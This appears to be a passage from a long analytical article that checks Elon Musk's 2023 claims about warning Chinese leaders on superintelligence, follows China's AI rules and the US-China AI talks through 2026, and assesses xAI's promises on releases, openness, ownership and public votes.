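| His warning about superintelligence struck home | "I think that resonated" | "That argument did resonate" |
| China would regulate | "I think they are taking action" | "I think they are going to regulate" |
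| China wanted an international framework | "Definitely interested" | Something "we should still aspire to" attempt |

Musk said he warned Chinese officials that a digital superintelligence could end up in charge of China instead of the Communist Party. His statements in the last row changed the most between Wednesday and Friday. On Wednesday he reported what he thought Beijing wanted, while on Friday he described what he would like the world to try and added that enforcement would be difficult.

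He told the story again that September to Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, in a conversation transcribed in Rev's *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism* (2023). He began with the objection, which he called the most common rebuttal he got from Western leaders, and continued, "So I went to China", which makes it sound as though he made the trip to answer them. Zhang (2023), in *Elon Musk's Chinese odyssey*, gives a more ordinary reason for his choice of meetings, which is that the ministers he saw were all critical figures for Tesla's business in the country.

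### What the answer needs

Musk's reason for expecting China to regulate AI did not depend on his trip to Beijing, and it was stronger than his evidence. No government wants a machine to unseat it, and the Chinese Communist Party, which allows no rivals, has more reason than most to worry about that.

But a government that fears being unseated by a superintelligence won't necessarily regulate AI. The Party might fear an American superintelligence more than a Chinese one and hurry to build its own in the hope of controlling it, much as Musk reacted to the same danger by founding an AI company.

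For Musk's answer to the objection to hold, Chinese rules would also have to slow the most advanced Chinese systems about as much as Western rules slowed Western ones, and each side would need a way to tell whether the other was complying. He suggested to Netanyahu that an infrared camera in space could detect a data centre, since one that uses 100 megawatts of electricity gives off 100 megawatts of heat. This is a good way to find a large data centre, but the heat is the same whether the computers are training a dangerous model or recommending videos.

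### What the Chinese side published

The official accounts of the ministers' meetings are about cars and trade. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qin Gang Meets with Chief Executive Officer of Tesla Elon Musk* (2023), Qin compares China-US relations to driving a Tesla, with both sides holding the wheel and braking in time to avoid "dangerous driving". Musk says that Tesla opposes decoupling, and the account does not mention AI.

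*China's commerce minister meets Elon Musk* (Zhong, 2023) relays a commerce ministry statement about trade and Tesla's growth. The industry minister came closest to AI when, according to *Minister of Industry and Information Technology meets with Elon Musk* (Ma, 2023), he and Musk discussed "intelligent connected vehicles". The industry ministry published only one sentence about the meeting and, as AP (2023) noted, gave no details.

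This is weak evidence against Musk. Chinese readouts are short and selective, and a ministry has little reason to publish a foreigner's warning that the Party could lose power. Ding was also a more natural person to warn than any of the three ministers. Musk had been making much the same argument for years, including to US state governors in 2017, so he probably made it in Beijing too.

On 13 July, a Reuters reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm that China was interested in a cooperative framework. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on July 13, 2023* (2023), Wang replied, "I'm not aware of what you mentioned," and added that China was ready to help establish a broad international mechanism for governing AI. TechCentral, a South African site, carried a Reuters story that quoted only the second part of his answer, so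 its readers would have thought he had more or less confirmed Musk's account. "Not aware" is a common way for a spokesman to avoid a question, and Wang neither confirmed nor denied the account.

It is harder to say whether the warning "resonated". Musk said on Wednesday only that he thought it had, and nobody else in the room has described the reaction. Officials who want a foreign company to keep investing also have good reason to appear receptive to its chief executive.

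China's leaders may have connected AI with their own survival. On the day Musk met Qin, Xi Jinping chaired a party meeting on national security that called for efforts to "safeguard political security" and for better security governance of AI and online data, according to AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023). The Party uses "political security" to mean, above all, keeping itself in power, so Musk's argument may have appealed to a concern his hosts already had. But judging by the rules they were writing at the time, they seem to have worried mainly about what AI would let people read and say.

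### The rules of April and July 2023

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, seven weeks before Musk's visit. The law firm newsletter *China Technology, Media and Telecom* (Bird & Bird, 2023) records that the regulator and six other departments released the final version on 13 July, to take effect on 15 August. On 14 July, the day after that release, Musk said that China was going to regulate and that the proof would be in the pudding.

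The rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. The Center for AI Safety, whose director was advising xAI, summarised the duties in its newsletter that month. A service must not generate content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. Providers must also respect intellectual property, protect personal information and avoid discriminatory training data. The newsletter slightly overstates the rules when it says that providers are criminally liable for what their services generate. The rules hold a provider responsible as the producer of the content, but it can be prosecuted only if it has broken the criminal law.

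These were some of the strictest rules on generative AI in the world. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in the newsletter, expected them to make it hard for smaller companies to offer services unless they already had compliance and censorship systems. At the time, no Chinese company had opened a large language model to the general public, and Baidu, the search company, was still waiting for permission to release its chatbot. This partly answers the objection about China leaping ahead, since OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without asking permission.

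But the objection is mainly about who builds the most powerful systems, and the rules did not restrict that. The April draft had covered research and development, but the final version did not apply to a laboratory that did not release its model to the public. It also did not address an AI escaping human control, the danger Musk said he had raised. Under these rules, a company could have trained a superintelligence in private and dealt with the regulator only when it wanted to sell access.

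Musk said on Wednesday that Chinese leaders "are taking action on regulation and are concerned about this risk". The rules show that they are taking action, but are not evidence that they are concerned about the risk. Officials narrowed the text in the weeks after he left, whatever effect his visit may have had on it.

### Gallagher's doubts and Musk's interests

Gallagher didn't believe that Beijing would cooperate. Musk had placed China on "Team Humanity". According to Edgerton, who covered the event for Bloomberg, Gallagher put the Communist Party on "Team Genocidal Communism", citing the party's threats to Taiwan and its use of technology to control the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Edgerton also quotes Musk as saying "aspirationally we're all on Team Humanity", which expresses a hope about Beijing rather than describing it.

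Gallagher asked, "In what other international framework have they been a constructive actor?" In The Washington Times (2023), he gave the example of scientific cooperation, saying that American experts had argued for sharing risky virus research with China and that the result was "a total, pandemic-level disaster". He was assuming that the research caused the Covid-19 pandemic. American intelligence agencies disagreed about the pandemic's origin, and most of those that had taken a side at the time leaned towards a natural one.

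China had agreed to stop making a refrigerant gas called CFC-11 under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions were rising again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China using air samples from South Korea and Japan. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell back within a few years. The treaty worked partly because outsiders could measure the gas without China's permission. Musk's heat-sensing camera would be a much poorer way to monitor AI.

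Gallagher also expected China to use AI in the near term for "total techno totalitarian control", and this argument is harder to answer. If he was right, the Party had a strong reason to want more powerful AI as well as a reason to fear it, and Musk considered only the reason to fear it.

Musk volunteered that he was "kind of pro-China" and had "some vested interests in China". That was an understatement, because Tesla's Shanghai factory had delivered more than half of the cars the company sold in 2022. He had reason to speak well of the government that licenses his factory, and he benefited greatly from good relations between the US and China. He also wanted Washington to regulate AI, and China's willingness to do the same would help his argument. These interests don't make his account false, and Tesla's importance is probably why the ministers received him, but listeners had only his word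 for what was said.

Musk wasn't entirely optimistic. Edgerton reports that he expected things to get "hot in the Pacific" before the question of Taiwan was settled, without saying how it would be settled. A war over Taiwan would presumably end any shared framework for AI.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

In October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that includes keeping AI under human control. Two weeks later, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI safety summit, which Musk also attended. The signatories said that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and might be hard to control. This is the best match for what Musk had claimed in July, because China and the United States both signed a text about the kind of danger he said he had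 described in Beijing. But the declaration commits the countries to keep talking and imposes no duties on developers.

China continued to regulate AI at home. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a new article on AI took effect in January 2026. The risk of losing control of AI appears in official documents, notably a safety framework that a national standards committee published in September 2024, but that framework is only guidance. The binding rules have mostly covered services and content, as they did in 2023.

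Chinese leaders have also kept proposing international bodies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025) announced that Premier Li Qiang would open a conference on global AI governance in Shanghai. At the conference, Li proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A question listed in UK Parliament's *Oral questions* (2026) refers to Xi's call for "extensive international cooperation" at the following year's conference.

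China has been more selective about frameworks that others design. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a plan for the responsible military use of AI, but China declined. Musk's "definitely interested" fairly described Beijing's stated policy, though Gallagher could reply that a government can easily favour a framework it expects to shape.

### The US–China dialogue

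Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials from the two governments met in Geneva the following May. The governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office. In November 2024 the two leaders agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Under Trump, AI came up again in economic talks, where American and Chinese teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on the subject, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September. Days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according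 to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House uses the term for all AI, whereas Musk used it in 2023 for something that did not yet exist.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the plan in November. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said each side will be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expects them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences and expected to advance the dialogue when the two leaders met in Shenzhen.

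They met there on 19 November. Xi said that the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this, so the public has only Bessent's account of the agreement, as it had only Musk's account of his talks in 2023.

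It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has held a session. The White House gave it a deadline, which makes the promise fairly easy to check, but didn't say what would count as a meeting. It would be generous to count an hour between two presidents who had many other subjects to cover. The same governments agreed on a Board of Trade in May, and China's commerce ministry announced that it had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That took about six months, so a late start for the AI dialogue wouldn't mean that either side had abandoned it. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

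Even frequent talks would fall well short of the regulatory framework Musk described, because a hotline and an exchange of testing methods don't bind any developer. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. In 2023 Musk and Gallagher argued about whether Beijing would accept international rules, but by late 2026 Washington was the one openly rejecting them.

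American governments have instead tried to deal with the race by limiting China's access to chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. If such controls work, they reduce the risk that China leaps ahead without requiring its agreement. They also give Beijing a reason to distrust American proposals for a joint slowdown.

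### Whether Musk had any influence

Musk correctly predicted that China would regulate AI and say it wanted international rules. He had much less basis for saying that it was regulating because of the risk he had described.

Nothing in the record supports crediting Musk with either. The draft rules came before his visit, as did a meeting on 28 April 2023 at which the Politburo told officials to develop AGI and guard against its risks. Xi's point in Shenzhen about human control dates back at least to September 2021, when a Chinese government committee issued a code of ethics saying that AI must always remain under human control.

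Others were making the same case to Chinese officials. On 30 May 2023, the day Musk met Qin, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Chinese scientists Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed it. In June, Sam Altman addressed a conference in Beijing by video and called for Chinese researchers to contribute to AI safety. Officials who became more worried about superintelligence that summer could therefore have heard about it from someone other than Musk.

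Evidence of Musk's influence might include a Chinese official crediting him, or the regulator adding a rule about loss of control soon after he left. But a spokesman asked directly about Musk said he wasn't aware of the matter, and the rules that appeared six weeks after the visit covered less than the draft. Musk may still have impressed someone in private, and minutes of his meeting with Ding could show it if China ever released them.

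## Smaller promises about products, ownership and public votes

Only a few people could confirm Musk's account of his talks in Beijing, but outsiders can check most of what he and his team said about their own company. At the launch Space, people asked them about products, chips, lawsuits and who would have a say in decisions. Some answers included a date, a number or a plan. In several, Musk said he was thinking aloud.

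| What they said | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First release, "hopefully, a couple of weeks or so" | Aim with a rough date | Grok opened to a limited number of US users on 4 November 2023 |
| Any verified human "should be allowed to have a vote" | Aim, offered as a first thought | No sign of a voting scheme by late 2026 |
| xAI is "not subject to the market-based incentives" | Description of xAI in 2023 | True until SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June 2026 |
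| "We're not going to understand the universe and not tell anyone" | Commitment | Partly kept: two sets of model weights, few papers |
| A "relatively small team" with a lot of computing power each | Aim | Plenty of computing power, but more than 1,200 staff by 2025 |
| Voltage transformers short "in about a year", electricity in two | Forecast | Roughly right, though transformers were already short |
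| "Hopefully" xAI is "not even worse" than OpenAI | Aim | Nothing to measure, but Musk has more control than anyone at OpenAI |

### The first release

Musk posted "Just released Grok" at nearly 1 am Eastern time on 5 November 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk unveils xAI's first product Grok* (2023). It was still the evening of 4 November in California, 113 days after the launch Space. If the team member meant a product would be ready in two weeks, Grok was 99 days late.

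Musk probably didn't mean that xAI would release a chatbot in two weeks, because the company had not yet trained the prototype. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI wrote that it had trained the prototype, Grok-0, after announcing itself in July, and it called the public version "the best we could do with 2 months of training". This supports the reading in the forum summary *Elon Musk Announces xAI* that xAI was promising more information.

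That promise seems to have failed too. TechCrunch (2023) noted that xAI had revealed nothing about how its models worked, or what they could do, until it published the Grok post. One of the few pieces of news before then came from Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, who said in September that xAI had signed a contract to train models on Oracle's cloud. A founder may have shared a small detail on Twitter in July, which would technically count as keeping the promise.

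Four months was still quick for a new company. By xAI's own figures, Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on all four benchmarks it reported, though the margin was 23.9% to 23.5% on one set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4 beat Grok-1 on all four. The company admitted that its models might have seen the benchmark questions during training, so it also used a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics published after it had collected its data. Grok-1 scored 59%, GPT-4 68% and Anthropic's Claude 2 55%.

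Grok's release date depends on which users count. The first users came from a waiting list. X offered Grok to all Premium subscribers in March 2024 and to non-paying users in December 2024, 17 months after xAI's launch.

### Staff, electricity and openness

Igor Babuschkin said at the launch Space that computing power per person was a really important indicator of whether a project would succeed. It may help, but xAI has had a great deal of it and that didn't put the company ahead. In March 2026 SpaceX's AI computers could draw one gigawatt, or about 830 kilowatts for each of 1,200 employees, as much as nearly 700 average American homes. By the end of that month all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left, and in November Musk conceded that his unreleased model was not as good as Anthropic's.

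Musk's forecast about shortages has held up better. He was partly describing the present, since buyers of transformers were already waiting about two years for delivery when he spoke, up from about one year in 2021. Electricity became a serious constraint on data centres roughly when he expected. In July 2024 the price that the largest American grid operator pays power stations to be available the following year rose about ninefold. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that he had chips he couldn't plug in. xAI ran its Memphis computers partly on gas turbines because it couldn't get enough power from the grid in time. Households didn't run short of power, however. Musk was also wrong to expect one shortage to replace another, since in June 2026 SpaceX still listed both AI processors and power among the things it might not be able to get.

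xAI has been open with some of its work. It released the weights of Grok-1 (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let other people run it) in March 2024, about four months after the chatbot appeared. It released the weights of its best model of 2024 in August 2025, about a year after that model came out, and its licence forbids using them to train other large models. Greg Yang published theoretical papers on neural networks in October 2023, but xAI has published much less research than Google DeepMind. At the launch Space a founder who had come from Alphabet complained of the red tape around working with outsiders, and Musk said he supported collaboration and "generally being actually open". He also argued that a company that innovates quickly doesn't need to hide things. By that argument, xAI could have released its models sooner.

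### From private company to public shares

Musk presented xAI's freedom from market pressure as a reason to trust its answers. He never said that the company would stay private, so he broke no promise when it went public. But if market pressure made Alphabet's AI less trustworthy, it should make Grok less trustworthy too.

xAI told the public in 2023 that it was separate from X Corp., but on 28 March 2025 it took over X's parent company in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debts. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. SpaceX accounted for both mergers as deals between "entities under common control". Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time, so no independent bidder tested either price. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives a price of $135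 a share and an expected first trading day of 12 June, just under three years after the launch Space. In October SpaceX renamed the AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence.

xAI had felt commercial pressure before the flotation. X came with advertisers to please and about $12 billion of debt. Shortly before the share sale, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds, largely to repay lenders, including those of X and xAI, and to buy radio spectrum. SpaceX also needed investors to believe in its growth, since it had lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

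AP's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX reports a profit* put the shares at $147.79 on 20 October, down from a peak near $201, and attributed the fall to investors' worries about spending on projects to compete with rivals such as Anthropic. That day SpaceX reported quarterly AI revenue of $7.56 billion, almost ten times the figure a year earlier. Much of it was rent from companies that use its computers, including Anthropic and Alphabet, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Musk founded xAI as an alternative to Google DeepMind, but SpaceX now rents computing power to DeepMind's owner. The rentals are good business and pay for Grok, but Grok can't use the processors that SpaceX rents out.

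Musk has found other ways to keep some of the freedom he valued. At the launch Space he complained that publicly traded companies are very easy to sue and that American class actions, in which many people sue together, work as "a tax on consumers". He said his own legal department was "currently zero". SpaceX's bylaws now ban shareholder class actions in any court or arbitration and waive jury trials, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). If more than three similar claims arrive within three years, the first goes ahead while the others wait, but its result doesn't bind them, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. It adds that courts have yet to decide whether SpaceX may ban class actions this way.

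Shareholders have few ways to tell Musk what to do. They can sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money or pay for takeovers in shares. An advertiser or a large customer for computing power probably has more influence over the AI business than an ordinary shareholder does.

Musk was more careful about Tesla, which was already public in 2023. He said any relationship between Tesla and xAI had to be "an arms length transaction", meaning one on terms that two unconnected companies would agree to. In October 2026 he said that Tesla and SpaceX had set up special committees to consider a merger and that a conflict of interest kept him out of their discussions. That fits his promise better than what he did in December 2023, when he had Nvidia send X 12,000 processors meant for Tesla, with X's later orders going to Tesla in exchange.

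### Ten dollars for a vote

The last question of the launch Space was whether the public should be involved in xAI's decisions if it built human-level AI. Musk answered that anyone who wanted a vote in xAI's future "ultimately should be allowed to" have one if they could prove they were a real person. "Maybe there's some normal fee like 10 bucks or something," he said, probably meaning a nominal fee. "I don't know." He called the idea the best thing he could think of right then.

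Musk was improvising, and the question assumed a success that xAI hasn't yet had, so it would be unfair to call this a broken commitment. The idea wasn't absurd. Later in 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot and trained a model on the result. Musk's version would have gone further, since he spoke of a vote in the company's future, but he didn't say what people would vote on or whether the result would bind him.

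There is no sign that xAI ever verified a voter or collected a fee. The closest thing to a public vote was a poll Musk ran on X in July 2024, asking whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI. PYMNTS's *Musk Polls X Users* reported more than 689,000 votes by the next morning, 68% of them in favour. Musk said the poll was "just to test the waters", because Tesla's board and shareholders would have to approve the investment. Hetzner's *Elon Musk promises Tesla shareholders a vote over buying equity* (2025) reported that a year later he promised Tesla's shareholders a vote on the same subject. They voted on a non-binding proposal that November, and more shares were for it than against, with many abstentions. Tesla invested about $2 billion in January 2026.

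Since June 2026 anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Class A shares in SpaceX, which owns Grok. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, and Musk owns about 92% of the Class B shares. The banks that ran the sale used their full option to buy extra shares (SpaceX, 2026), and the prospectus puts Musk's share of the votes in that case at about 82.3%. All the Class A shares together carried 11.6%, and the 639 million in the sale carried just under 1%, so their buyers could not have outvoted him. SpaceX paid for its takeover of Cursor in August with new Class A shares, which will have lowered his percentage, but probably by less than one point.

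There are only about 7.5 billion Class A shares, fewer than one per person. Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board for as long as any Class B shares exist. SpaceX doesn't need a majority of independent directors, because Nasdaq exempts companies that one shareholder controls.

Small shareholders have few other ways to influence the company. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the move to Texas law had made it harder to put proposals to a shareholder vote. SpaceX also bars anyone with less than 3% of its shares from suing the directors on the company's behalf. At October's price, a 3% stake would cost about $58 billion.

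On 19 October Musk promised to give "every kid in America" one SpaceX share next year, without explaining how he would distribute the shares. About 73 million Americans are under 18, so the shares would cost almost $11 billion at the next day's price and carry about 0.1% of the votes. Most of the children would be too young to vote their shares, and the offer is much more like a gift than a say in the company.

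Musk could still carry out his 2023 idea with hardly anyone's agreement, by promising to cast his votes on some question about Grok the way a public ballot told him to. He did something similar in December 2022, when he asked Twitter's users whether he should step down as its head and said he would abide by the result. About 57% said yes, and he handed the job to Linda Yaccarino the following June. That poll had no check for bots, which the ten-dollar fee might have provided.

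Musk's hope that xAI would not be "even worse" than OpenAI came from his story about why OpenAI exists. He had wanted a counterweight to Google, where Larry Page's extra voting rights gave Page "total control" as long as Sergey Brin or Eric Schmidt supported him. SpaceX is hardly more open or less commercial than the OpenAI he complained about. OpenAI has released the weights of some models too, and xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status.

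On control, SpaceX is further than OpenAI from what Musk wanted. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial arm, although critics doubt its independence because the two boards largely overlap. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after staff and investors revolted. SpaceX's directors couldn't remove Musk against his will. *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* (2026), a Reuters analysis in The Star, concluded that "the only person who can fire Musk is Musk".
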